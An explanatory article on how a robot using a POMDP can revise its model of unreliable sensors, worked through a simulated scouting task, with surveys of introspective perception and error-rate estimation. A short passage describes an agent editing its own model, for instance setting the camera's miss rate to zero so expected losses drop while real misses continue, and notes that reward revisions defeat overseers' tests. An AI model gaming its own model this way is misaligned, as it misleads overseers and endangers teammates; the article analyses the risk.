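# How a robot can revise its model of its own sensors, and the risks of letting an agent revise its decision model

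## What is in a robot's decision model, and which parts can change?

A robot with imperfect sensors chooses its actions using a decision model, which is a mathematical description of the possible states of the world, the effects of the robot's actions, the behaviour of its sensors and the rewards it should pursue. Engineers usually write this model before the robot starts work. If they overrate a sensor, the robot will repeat the same kind of mistake, so researchers have looked for ways to let a robot correct its model from its own errors. Such a correction, called a model revision, can improve the robot's decisions, but it also means that the robot's teammates and supervisors are working with a machine that differs from the one that was tested.

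### A scouting task

The question is easiest to follow in a task simple enough to calculate by hand, such as the one in *Is It My Looks?*, a 2018 study by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues from the University of Southern California and two US Army institutions. In it, people search simulated towns of 15 buildings with a virtual robot as their scout. The robot carries a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect armed gunmen, and a microphone that can pick up suspicious conversations. It scans a building and declares it safe or dangerous. The human teammate then decides whether to wear protective gear inside. The gear takes 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off. Anyone who enters a dangerous building without it is injured, and the team loses three minutes. The mission fails if the team has not entered all 15 buildings within ten minutes.

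Under these rules, wearing the gear in every building would take 15 × 40 = 600 seconds, the whole ten minutes. Never wearing it is no better if the town holds many threats, since three injuries use up nine minutes. The teammate therefore needs the robot's advice, but the experimenters set the accuracy of the robot's observations at 80%, so it misjudged 3 of the 15 buildings in each town. When the teammate enters a building, they find out whether the robot was right. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) states this explicitly for an earlier version of the task. A robot that also receives this feedback could learn from it.

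### The parts of the model

The robot's decision model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe acting in a world seen only through unreliable observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six parts. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) gives the fullest account of how those parts fit the scouting task.

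Each *state* specifies where the robot and its teammate are, how healthy the teammate is, how much time has passed, and whether there are gunmen or chemicals in the building. The robot can read its own position without error, but it cannot observe the threats directly. The *actions* that matter here are the two declarations, "safe" and "dangerous".

A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the robot's action. If a building contains chemicals, calling it safe has a high probability of harming the teammate's health, and calling it dangerous has a low one. Neither probability is 0 or 1, because the teammate may ignore the advice. The model therefore includes an assumption about human behaviour, and this assumption varies between researchers. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which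 reuses the protective-gear decision in a search-and-rescue mission, assumes that a person with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends.

The *observations* are the sensor readings, and the *observation function* gives the probability of each reading in each state. For a camera that looks for gunmen, the function is set by two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the probability of a "danger" reading when a gunman is present, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of the same reading when nobody is there. The miss rate, the probability of a "clear" reading when a gunman is present, is one minus the hit rate. Most of what follows concerns these numbers, because an engineer who is too optimistic about a sensor will set them wrong, which can lead the robot to make bad decisions.

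The last part of the model is the *rewards*, which assign a value to each state. In the scouting task, the reward is highest once the teammate has explored every building, rises with the teammate's health, and falls as time passes. The weights on these factors set the robot's priorities. Wang and colleagues note that a robot with a lower weight on health may let its teammate walk into risky buildings to finish sooner. If time had a lower weight, the robot might keep scanning until it was almost certain.

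The robot can declare "safe" or "dangerous". For each declaration, it works out how likely each outcome is and uses the reward function to calculate the expected reward, then chooses the declaration with the higher one.

### One reading, worked through

Since the threats are hidden, the robot has to act on a *belief*, meaning the probabilities that it assigns to the possible states. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, Kaelbling and colleagues compute the new belief *b′* in a state *s′* from the old belief *b* as

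b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Here *T* is the transition function and *O* is the observation function. The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's effect on the world. Dividing by the last term, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the scouting task, scanning a building does not change its contents, so the sum equals the old belief and the formula reduces to the usual form of Bayes' rule.

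Some illustrative values (they do not come from the experiments) show what the rule does. Suppose that 30% of buildings hold a gunman, that gunmen are the only threat and that the camera is the only sensor. A healthy camera has a 95% hit rate, hence a 5% miss rate, and a 5% false-alarm rate. The camera reads "clear". Then

P(gunman | clear) = (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 ÷ 0.680 ≈ 2.2%

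In a thousand such buildings, 300 hold a gunman. The camera wrongly reads "clear" in 15 of those and correctly reads "clear" in 665 of the 700 empty ones, so 15 of the 680 "clear" buildings are dangerous. By the same method, a "danger" reading raises the probability of a gunman from 30% to 89%.

Whether 2.2% is low enough to go without gear depends on the consequences of each choice. If only time matters and gear prevents all injury, wearing it always takes 40 seconds, while going without it loses 180 seconds with probability *p*. Gear is therefore worth wearing when 180*p* > 40, or when *p* is above about 22%. The probability is far below this threshold after a "clear" reading and far above it after a "danger" reading. Without a camera, it would stay at 30%, and the best policy for each building considered separately would be to wear gear, which would use up the entire mission. The camera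 reduces the average time lost per building from 40 seconds to 15.5.

The 22% figure depends on these particular rules. The 2015 and 2016 versions of the task had eight buildings, the gear took 30 seconds to put on and 30 seconds to take off, and an injury sent the team back to the beginning of the town. An injury in the last building therefore lost the team far more time than one in the first, so the threshold for wearing gear fell as the mission went on.

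All of this assumes that the 5% miss rate is correct. Wang and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that an experimenter can make the robot less able either by giving it worse readings or by letting it over- or underestimate the accuracy of its sensors. The two are easy to confuse. In one of their sample explanations, the robot says that its image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time. If the miss rate in the example were 30% and everything else stayed the same, a "clear" reading would leave a 12% chance of danger. A robot with the correct miss rate in its observation function would calculate that figure, but one with the same poor camera and the old 5% in its model would calculate 2.2% and be overconfident about every building it clears.

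Revising the model raises the robot's estimate of danger after a "clear" reading from 2.2% to 12%, but it cannot repair the camera. The recommendation stays the same because 12% is still below the time-only threshold of 22%. The miss rate would have to exceed about 63% before a "clear" reading left enough danger to justify the gear. A better model can therefore make the robot's stated confidence more accurate without changing its advice.

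Kaelbling and colleagues describe planning as a problem that starts from a "complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics, and the robot's beliefs match the true probabilities only if it has such a model. They also show that a properly computed belief contains everything past data can reveal about the present state, but this too depends on the model being right. A robot that kept only its current belief would have thrown away the record of misses from which it might have learned that its camera was bad.

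### Four levels of change

Much of what people loosely call learning in a robot is not a change of model. It helps to separate four levels.

The shallowest change is to the robot's belief about the world, while its model stays fixed. After a scan, the probability of a gunman in the café drops from 30% to 2.2%, and the robot moves on to the next building. Every POMDP robot updates its belief this way at every scan. The miss rate in its model stays at 5%, even if the robot overlooks many gunmen.

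The robot can also change its belief about a *fault variable*, a hidden part of the state that records whether a sensor is working or broken. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) explain in their survey, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, that the state of a POMDP can describe the robot itself as well as its surroundings. The designers write one observation function for a working camera and another for a broken one, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the building and the camera together. The model stays as the designers wrote it, although the robot gives "clear" readings less weight after a run of misses, which looks like learning from the outside. The miss rate that the robot in effect applies always lies between the two rates the designers supplied.

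At the third level, the robot learns the probabilities. It replaces the 5% miss rate with an estimate from its own experience, and it may do the same for the transition function, for instance by estimating how often its teammate follows advice. This level overlaps with the previous one. Lauri and colleagues describe a method, Bayesian reinforcement learning, that treats unknown parameters of the model as extra state variables, so learning a miss rate is also a belief update, but in a larger model. The practical difference is how much the designers fix in advance. They choose the two settings of a fault variable, but for a learned miss rate they choose a starting guess and a learning procedure, and the robot's experience in the field determines the value.

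The deepest level covers new variables, new rewards and new update rules. A robot might add smoke to its list of possible states after finding that its camera fails in smoky rooms, or change how it learns. Changes to the reward deserve particular attention because they can alter advice without any new fact about the world. Suppose the robot with the 30% miss rate and the 12% chance of danger now counts the harm of an injury as heavily as the delay, making an injury equivalent to losing 360 seconds. The threshold falls to 11%, so the advice for the same building and the same reading changes to wearing gear. This change makes the robot more cautious, but an equally small edit in the other direction would make it less cautious.

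A robot revises its decision model when it learns probabilities or adopts new variables, rewards or update rules. Updating its beliefs about the world or about a fault variable is not a revision. It seems right to count Bayesian learning of a miss rate as a revision, although it could formally be described as belief updating, because the robot then makes decisions using numbers that differ from the ones people examined.

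How much an overseer (a person with the authority to correct, stop or change the robot) can learn from testing before deployment depends on which parts of the model can change. If the model is fixed, even if it includes a fault variable, the overseer can in principle enter any history of readings and errors and see what the robot would recommend. If the robot learns its probabilities, the test has to cover the learning procedure and the range of data the robot could plausibly encounter. If the rewards can change, the overseer may learn little from old tests, since the robot might no longer rank outcomes in the same way.

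Formal guarantees are also limited by the model. Most of the robotics work that Lauri and colleagues survey takes the dynamics, observation and reward models as given, and they caution that methods with safety constraints are safe only with respect to the model, which may differ from the real task. Revising the model could narrow that gap, but a guarantee proved for the old model does not carry over to the new one.

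Kaelbling and colleagues concede that their agent appears to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that its beliefs come from a correct model, so the expected reward is the true one. That argument fails if the agent can edit the model. If it lowers the camera's assumed miss rate from 5% to zero, its expected losses fall, but the camera still misses as many gunmen as before.

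### The proposal of 2018

The idea of revising the model came from a promise the robot made in the scouting task. In some missions of the 2018 experiment, the robot acknowledged each mistake and said it would update its algorithms after returning to base. It did not change its behaviour during the mission, and the promise alone had no significant effect on the participants. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the participants never saw the robot improve.

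The paper ends with a plan for the next version. The robot's POMDP would explicitly represent the possibility of a sensor failure, so standard belief updating could lower the robot's confidence in its vision system after each miss. The paper adds that reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards that follow its actions, could in general update "any aspect" of the POMDP. This second proposal is much broader. With a sensor-failure variable, the robot would update its beliefs within the designers' model, whereas "any aspect" includes the learned probabilities and, read literally, the rewards.

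The paper ends with a warning that a robot that can change its decision model will make it harder to maintain people's trust and transparency, which is how well people can understand what the robot is doing and why. The experiment did not test this prediction, but it is plausible even for the modest proposal. A teammate sees only that a "clear" camera reading led to the verdict "safe" in the third building and "dangerous" in the tenth, and cannot see whether the robot has rewritten its model or only updated its belief about a fault variable.

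## How can a robot lower its confidence in a sensor after a miss?

In some missions, Wang and colleagues had the robot promise after each mistake to update its algorithms. To keep such a promise, a robot needs a rule for how far to lower its confidence in a sensor after a miss. That rule depends on how the robot's model represents reliability. The model may treat a camera as either working or broken, as having an unknown miss rate, or as reliable only in certain conditions. Depending on the model, the same three misses can make a robot almost certain that its camera has failed or leave its advice unchanged.

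We can compare these options using the earlier camera example, in which 30% of buildings contain gunmen, the camera's miss and false-alarm rates are both 5%, and the robot advises gear when the probability of danger reaches about 22%. We also assume that the teammate confirms every miss by walking into a "clear" building and finding a gunman. In practice, a robot may not know whether its camera was at fault, but that is a separate problem.

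### A camera that either works or does not

The simplest option is a fault variable with two values. A working camera misses 5% of gunmen. A broken one detects nothing, so it reads "clear" in every building and misses them all. Suppose the designers give the camera a 2% chance of being broken at the start. After one confirmed miss, Bayes' rule gives

P(broken | miss) = (0.02 × 1) ÷ (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.020 ÷ 0.069 ≈ 29%

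Imagine a thousand robots that each face a gunman. Twenty have a broken camera, and all of them miss. The other 980 have a working camera, and 49 of them miss through bad luck. So 20 of the 69 robots that miss have a broken camera.

Repeated misses are easier to handle with odds. A broken camera is 20 times as likely to miss as a working one, so each miss multiplies the odds of a fault by 20. The odds start at 1 to 49 (2%) and rise to 20 to 49 (29%) after one miss, 400 to 49 (89%) after two, and 8,000 to 49 (99%) after three. This calculation assumes the misses are independent once the camera's condition is known, so it overstates the evidence from misses with a shared cause, such as smoke drifting through several buildings.

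To give advice, the robot has to allow for both possibilities. If *q* is the probability that the camera is broken, the chance of a "clear" reading is *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) with a gunman present and *q* + 0.95(1 − *q*) without one. Therefore

P(gunman | clear) = 0.30[q + 0.05(1 − q)] ÷ (0.30[q + 0.05(1 − q)] + 0.70[q + 0.95(1 − q)])

The probability of danger is 2.2% if the camera is known to work, and a 2% chance of a fault raises it to 3.0%. After one, two and three misses, it is 13%, 28% and 30%. The advice changes after the second miss, when the probability passes 22%. The third miss raises it only slightly because the robot already gives the camera almost no weight and would estimate 30% without a camera. The advice changes when *q*, the probability of a fault, passes about 64%.

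Readings other than misses also change *q*. A broken camera never reads "danger", so a single "danger" reading shows that the camera works and lowers *q* to zero. A correct "clear" reading raises *q* slightly, because a working camera reads "clear" in 95% of empty buildings and a broken one does so in all of them. Ten correct "clear" readings in a row would raise *q* from 2% to 3.3%.

However, the robot can only recognise faults its designers thought of. Suppose the lens gets dirty and the miss rate rises to 30%. The camera still detects most gunmen, and after each detection the robot concludes that nothing is wrong, so it keeps using the 5% figure. The designers could add a "dirty" setting, but they would have to anticipate the problem and guess the miss rate it causes.

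### A camera with an unknown miss rate

Alternatively, the robot can treat the miss rate as an unknown number and estimate it. The usual tool is the *Beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts. Here α counts misses and β counts detections, and the estimated miss rate is α ÷ (α + β). Each miss adds one to α and each detection adds one to β. Empty buildings do not count, because the camera has nothing to miss there. (The Dirichlet distribution extends this counting to more than two outcomes, which helps a robot learn other parts of its model.)

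The starting values express how much the designers think they know. If they set α to 1 and β to 19, the robot begins as if it had already seen one miss in 20 trials, so its estimate is 5%. After three real misses, the estimate is

(1 + 3) ÷ (20 + 3) = 4 ÷ 23 ≈ 17%

This robot becomes less confident, but much more slowly than the one with the fault variable:

| Confirmed misses in a row | Fault variable: chance that the camera is broken | Fault variable: danger after "clear" | Beta: estimated miss rate | Beta: danger after "clear" |
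|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3.0% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 89% | 28% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 30% | 17% | 7.3% |

The advice changes only when the estimated miss rate passes about 63%. After *k* misses in a row, the estimate is (1 + *k*) ÷ (20 + *k*), which first exceeds 63.3% at *k* = 32. A town of 15 buildings holds four or five gunmen on average, so the camera would have to miss every gunman in about seven towns. The team loses three minutes of a ten-minute mission with each miss, so the mission would have failed long before the 32nd miss.

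Before any miss, the robot with the fault variable expects to miss 6.9% of gunmen and the robot with the Beta prior expects to miss 5%. These expectations are similar, but the robots differ in how likely they think a very bad camera is. The first assigns a 2% chance to a camera that misses everything. For the second, the probability that the miss rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)¹⁹, so the chance of a miss rate above one half is about two in a million. The second robot will therefore attribute a long run of misses to bad luck. With the same sensor and evidence, how fast a robot learns depends largely on what its designers assumed before the mission.

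The designers can speed up learning by imagining fewer trials. A tenth of a miss in two trials also gives a starting estimate of 5%, but the advice then changes after the fourth miss. The estimate is also less stable, since a single unlucky miss by a healthy camera would raise it to 37%. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), which describes a method for deciding which members of a robot team to believe, uses an even weaker prior. Each newly encountered robot starts with α and β both equal to 1, which gives a neutral trust score of 0.5. For the scouting camera, this would mean a starting miss rate of 50% and new advice after a single miss. Such a prior is sensible for an unfamiliar robot, but it ignores what the designers know about a camera they have tested.

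Another way to speed up learning is to give failures extra weight. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, for a surgical robot that helps an operator to stitch. Tissue or parts of the robot often block the camera's view. At each moment the robot records a success if it can see at least one of two tracking markers and a failure if it sees neither. A success adds one fixed amount to α, which counts successes in their system, and a failure adds another to β. Hu and colleagues tuned both amounts by experiment. The resulting confidence determines how far the robot follows its own target rather than the one it predicts for the operator.

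If each miss by the scouting camera counted five times, the advice would change after seven misses instead of 32. But the resulting score would no longer estimate the miss rate. A healthy camera that misses 5% of gunmen would eventually score 21%. This may be harmless in a controller that only uses the score to blend two targets, but it is a problem for a robot that reports its confidence to a teammate as a percentage.

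Combining the two representations seems better. The designers can keep the 2% chance of a dead camera and use the Beta distribution for the other 98%. The chance of a dead camera is then 29%, 81% and 97% after one, two and three misses, and the advice still changes after the second miss. If the camera has merely become worse, a detection rules out a dead camera, and the estimate then comes from the Beta distribution. After 30 misses in 100 encounters with gunmen, the estimated miss rate would be 26%, close to the true 30%.

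### A camera that fails in certain conditions

Both approaches give the camera a single miss rate at any one time, which may be an average over very different situations. Suppose glare affects 5% of buildings, and the camera misses 81% of gunmen in glare but only 1% elsewhere. The overall miss rate is still 5%. Yet a "clear" reading leaves a 27% chance of danger in glare and a 0.4% chance elsewhere, if the false-alarm rate stays the same. The robot should therefore advise gear in glare even before the camera has missed anyone, and it should not lose confidence in the camera elsewhere because of misses in glare.

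Engineers can write a test for each bad condition. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) gives the example of counting feature points, the distinctive spots that vision software follows from one image to the next. If the camera faces a blank surface, the count is low, which indicates that tracking may fail. Like the fault variable, this method only covers conditions that engineers have thought of in advance.

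*Introspective perception* replaces these tests with a second model that learns to predict, from the raw input, when the vision system will fail. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Introspective Perception* for a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance of obstacles, and its planner chose from 78 short candidate paths. To find out when the vision system was wrong, the researchers also recorded images from a stereo camera and treated the stereo depth as the truth. They scored each image by the share of paths that the drone had correctly classified as free or blocked. Their data set held 60,000 images from summer and winter, and they used 50,000 of them for training.

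In flight, the second model gave every image a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and shifted position for three seconds, without turning, to get a better view. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in. Daftry and colleagues report that the drone did significantly better with the second model than without it, especially among dense trees. The alerts came during overexposure, sudden rotation and flight over open ground, which the drone had not seen before. The model also identified bad images better than the vision system's own measure of uncertainty.

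The robot in the scouting task needs separate numbers for misses and false alarms in its observation function, which a single score for the whole image does not provide. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a model to predict the two separately for each small patch of an image. They drove a wheeled robot for more than 1.4 km, indoors and outdoors, and used a depth sensor to check its stereo vision. The predicted errors fell into two main groups, one caused by glare and reflections and the other by dark strips at the bottom of walls. When the model abstained on the 30% of cases where it was least certain, its accuracy rose by 6% to more than 96%. However, sunlight interfered with the depth sensor, so they could collect outdoor training data only when there was little sun. The model may therefore have learned least about strong sunlight, one of the most likely causes of glare.

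The later paper *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) generalised the method and described how robots could collect the training data without human labelling. A few robots in a fleet can carry an expensive sensor as a reference for the others. A robot can also compare its estimate of an object's position with a better estimate made after seeing the object from more angles. The robot can then use the predicted errors in a POMDP, where a more accurate observation function leads to more accurate beliefs.

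The paper also notes that the second model describes the errors of one particular vision system, so if engineers retrain the vision system, they must retrain the second model too. Otherwise, the robot would judge the new vision system by the old one's errors. Rabiee and Biswas expect small updates to need only light retraining.

#### A test against counting failures

Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, tested whether such predictions help a robot avoid failures. Their wheeled robot planned routes on a map of places and connections. It kept a belief about the chance of failure on each connection and updated that belief by multiplying odds, as with the fault variable. The evidence came from actual failures and from a network's predictions. The network used the image patches where the second model predicted vision errors to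 predict whether those errors would stop the robot.

The researchers compared the new method with an established planner that counts past failures on each connection. The established planner resembles the Beta approach, with a separate count for every place. They trained the new method in one set of environments and tested both planners in others: a 60 m² indoor maze, a building floor of more than 400 m², and a simulated town. A severe failure was one that ended the task, such as a collision.

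| Setting | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed by counting failures | Severe failures avoided with introspection | Severe failures avoided by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 (100%) | 5 (55%) |
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 (93%) | 9 (60%) |

The planner that counts failures has to fail on a connection before it can learn to avoid it. With introspection, the robot could recognise a reflective surface or a textureless obstacle from experience elsewhere. To check that the second model was responsible, Rabiee and colleagues trained a network to predict failures directly from whole images. This network did about as well as introspection in a familiar simulated environment but clearly worse in a new one.

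The results on real robots come from few tasks. In the maze, the gap between 100% and 73% is a difference of three tasks. In simulation, the network correctly predicted failures a little over 70% of the time, and most of its errors involved hazards that looked very different from those in training. With introspection, the faults a robot can predict depend on its training data instead of a list written by its designers. The training data is much larger than such a list but still has gaps.

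#### What to do with a doubtful reading

A robot that suspects an image is unreliable must decide how much weight to give it. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) feed an image classifier's output directly into the robot's belief update, along with an estimate of the classifier's uncertainty. They tried two ways to use this estimate. The robot can discard any reading whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, or it can mix the classifier's output with a uniform guess, giving the guess more weight as uncertainty grows. In the mixed version, the robot ignores the reading once uncertainty reaches 0.5.

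In the scouting task, suppose the classifier gives a 5% probability of a gunman. If the robot fully trusts this reading, its belief that there is a gunman falls from 30% to 2.2%. If the uncertainty is 0.4, the mixed probability is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%, and the belief falls only to 11%. If the robot discards the reading, the belief stays at 30% and the robot advises gear.

Schäfers and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with real or synthetic images, some of which they corrupted with noise. In three of the four environments, it performed well at every noise level and, until almost all the images were noisy, beat a planner that ignored them. Discarding doubtful readings had mixed results. In a task where the robot had to recognise flowers, the version that discarded nothing did best, probably because a poor guess was still better than none. In a traffic-light task, the classifier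 was often confident and wrong about noisy images, and an uncertainty estimate cannot catch such errors. Discarding also lowered scores when the images were clean. In the traffic-light task, the average fell from −3.57 to −4.47, compared with −15.4 for a planner that ignored the images.

### How a sensor regains the robot's confidence

Some faults go away. Dust blows off a lens, or the robot moves out of the sun, and a robot that never forgave its camera would waste a good sensor. With a fault variable, the designers can allow for recovery in the transition function. Suppose that between one building and the next, a broken camera has a 10% chance of recovering and a working one has a 0.2% chance of failing. Before each new reading, the probability of a fault becomes

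q′ = 0.9q + 0.002(1 − q)

In the long run, these rates keep about 2% of cameras broken, which matches the original prior. If the robot has just seen two misses and *q* is 89%, then without further evidence *q* falls to 80%, 72%, 65% and 59% over the next four buildings. At the fourth building, *q* is below 64%, so the robot again declares buildings safe after a "clear" reading. It trusts the camera again only because time has passed. This is reasonable if the camera was dusty but dangerous if the lens is cracked, so the recovery rate for permanent damage should be zero until someone replaces the part.

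Without the small chance of a new failure, a single "danger" reading would set *q* to exactly zero. No number of later misses could then raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the current odds, which would be zero.

A robot with a Beta estimate can recover by discounting old data. Before adding each new result, it multiplies both counts by a number slightly below one. With a factor of 0.9, the total count settles at ten, so the estimate reflects the equivalent of about ten encounters. Confidence also falls faster. Starting from one miss in 20 trials, the advice changes after 14 misses in a row instead of 32. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which estimates the reliability of agents that share what they perceive, also uses Beta distributions and discounts some older contradictions by their age.

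Forgetting old encounters makes the estimate less stable. With a memory of ten encounters, one miss raises an estimate of 5% to 14.5%. A run of good luck can also make the estimate too low. A camera with a true miss rate of 5% has a 36% chance of detecting 20 gunmen in a row, after which the robot would put the miss rate at about 1%. Designers can prevent this by letting the counts drift back to their starting values instead of towards zero.

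In some systems it makes sense not to restore lost confidence. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns robots controlled by neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements. When a camera view drops out, the system substitutes a predicted image and runs several reliability checks on it. If any check fails, the system stops using that source of predictions for the rest of the episode. Prediction errors can build up after the interruption, so there is little reason to expect a rejected source to improve. The robot can also keep working, since it has learned to act without the missing view.

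Many sensors neither break nor recover suddenly but wear out gradually. Chin and Pinciroli (2025), in *BayesCPF*, studied this with a swarm of robots that estimate the share of black tiles on a black-and-white floor. Each robot reads a tile's colour correctly with a probability *b* that declines over time. Nobody tells the robot which readings were wrong. It uses its own readings and its neighbours' estimates to work out the share of black tiles, *f*, and then asks what accuracy would explain the proportion of black readings it has seen. That proportion should be

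bf + (1 − b)(1 − f)

If 90% of the tiles are black, a fall in sensor accuracy from 95% to 70% lowers the share of black readings from 86% to 66%, which the robot can notice. If half the tiles are black, half the readings will be black whatever the accuracy, so the robot can't detect the fall from that share. This helps to explain why the method worked better on floors where one colour dominated. The robots also limit how many old observations they use, because the sensor was more accurate when it made them. In simulated and physical experiments, Chin and Pinciroli found that the swarm's estimates were competitive with those of robots that knew their sensors' true accuracy, especially when the assumptions about wear and initial accuracy were right.

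Their robots track *b* with an extended Kalman filter, a version of a standard method for estimating a quantity that changes over time. Engineers have long used a related method, *adaptive Kalman filtering*, to adjust the weight a filter gives to a sensor's measurements of something continuous, such as distance. An ordinary Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual one. For a single quantity, it moves *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*) of the way, where *P* is the variance of the prediction error and *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. If both are 1, the estimate moves halfway.

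An adaptive filter revises *R*, the variance it assumes for the sensor's noise, as measurements arrive. The gaps between predictions and measurements should have a variance of *P* + *R*, where *P* is the variance of the prediction error. If the gaps are persistently larger than that, the filter treats the sensor as noisier and raises *R*. With *P* = 1 and *R* = 9, the estimate moves only a tenth of the way towards each measurement. When the gaps shrink, the filter lowers *R* and gives the sensor more weight again. Large gaps can also mean that the world is changing faster than the model predicts, in which case raising *R* makes the filter give measurements less weight when it should give them more.

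How quickly the robot must notice wear depends on how much error its plan can tolerate. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, 2026) calculate the largest error in an observation function at which a fixed policy still achieves a required value. The worst-case value can only fall as the permitted error grows, so their algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly narrowing an interval. It handles both constant and time-varying errors, and they ran it on problems with tens of thousands of states.

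The scouting task is small enough to do this by hand. If the robot keeps advising gear only after a "danger" reading, the average time lost per building is 13.4 + 42*m* seconds, where *m* is the miss rate. If the team can accept an average loss of at most 20 seconds per building, the highest acceptable miss rate is about 16%. A robot whose estimate passes that level should request camera maintenance, even though its advice for each building would not change.

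## How does the robot know that the sensor was at fault?

All these updates start from a miss that the teammate has confirmed, but robots rarely get such confirmation. A "clear" reading looks the same whether the building is empty or the camera has missed someone, so the robot can only detect the error by comparing the reading with something it trusts more. Daftry and colleagues used stereo depth for this comparison on their drone, and Rabiee and Biswas used a depth sensor. The scouting robot could use an injury, another sensor or a report from its teammate.

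An injury proves that the verdict "safe" was wrong, but it may not reveal which sensor was at fault, because several sensors contributed to that verdict. Suppose that 10% of buildings also contain chemicals and that the chemical sensor has the same 5% error rates as the camera. When both sensors read "clear", there is a 2.2% chance of a gunman and a 0.6% chance of chemicals. If the teammate is then injured and the robot does not learn the cause, it should put the chance that the camera missed a gunman at about 80%.

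The reference may also arrive too late for the robot to act on it, as when a crash reveals that a sensor was wrong. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* recounts that the Japanese lunar lander Resilience landed hard in June 2025 after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres.

### One alarm rate, several explanations

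Without a reference, the robot can still count how often its camera reads "danger". In the running example, the camera alarms in 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32% of buildings. Other combinations produce the same figure, even if the false-alarm rate stays at 5%:

| Buildings with gunmen | Camera's hit rate | Buildings with an alarm | Danger after "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 32% | 2.2% |
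| 40% | 72.5% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% | 59% | 32% | 30% |

The robot cannot tell from alarm counts alone whether the camera is worse or the town is more dangerous. Statisticians call quantities that the data cannot determine *unidentifiable*. Scanning more buildings would measure the 32% more precisely, but it would not help the robot choose between the rows of the table. The choice affects the robot's advice, because if the last row is correct, the teammate should wear gear even after a "clear" reading.

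One outside fact would settle the question. If the robot knows that 30% of buildings hold gunmen and that the false-alarm rate is 5%, the hit rate must be 95%. But if the true share is 40% and the robot believes it is 30%, it will conclude that the camera's hit rate is 95% when it is actually 72.5%.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

A second camera helps less than one might expect. Call the original camera A, and suppose camera B has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In 100 buildings, on average, both cameras raise an alarm in 26, only A does in 6, only B does in 8, and neither does in 60. The robot sees these four counts but does not know which camera was right when they disagreed.

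If the robot assumes camera A is always right, B appears to miss 6 of 32 gunmen, or 19%. If it assumes B is always right, A appears to miss 8 of 34, or 24%, which is nearly five times its real miss rate. Both interpretations fit the counts, as does the true one, so which camera the robot finds at fault depends on which one it chose as the reference.

We can work out how much evidence the robot needs by counting the unknowns. Each sensor has two, its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, and each town adds one, its share of dangerous buildings. With *n* sensors there are 2ⁿ patterns of readings. Their frequencies must add up to 1, so each town supplies 2ⁿ − 1 independent frequencies.

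| Sensors and towns | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one town | 3 | 1 |
| Two sensors, one town | 5 | 3 |
| Three sensors, one town | 7 | 7 |
| Two sensors, two towns | 6 | 6 |

Three sensors are enough if their errors are independent given what is actually in the building. Suppose a third camera, C, alarms in 80% of buildings with a gunman and 20% of those without one. If A were perfect, every building where it alarmed would hold a gunman, so C would alarm equally often in those buildings whether or not B did. In fact, C alarms in 79% of the buildings where A and B both alarm, but in only 49% of those where A alarms and B does not. The robot can therefore rule out that A is perfect without entering a building.

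*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general method for such problems. It considers patient records, where several observers may classify the same patient and nobody knows the true answer. The EM algorithm estimates each observer's error rates by alternating between two calculations. The scouting robot would start with a rough guess at the error rates and use it to calculate the probability that each building holds a gunman. It would then use those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeat both calculations until the estimates barely changed.

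If A reads "clear" in a building where B and C read "danger", a majority vote would count this as a miss by A. With the error rates above, however, the probability of a gunman is only 45%, because A is the best camera. The algorithm therefore counts the building as 0.45 of a miss for A and 0.55 of a false alarm each for B and C. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as a slow but sure way to find the estimates that best fit the data.

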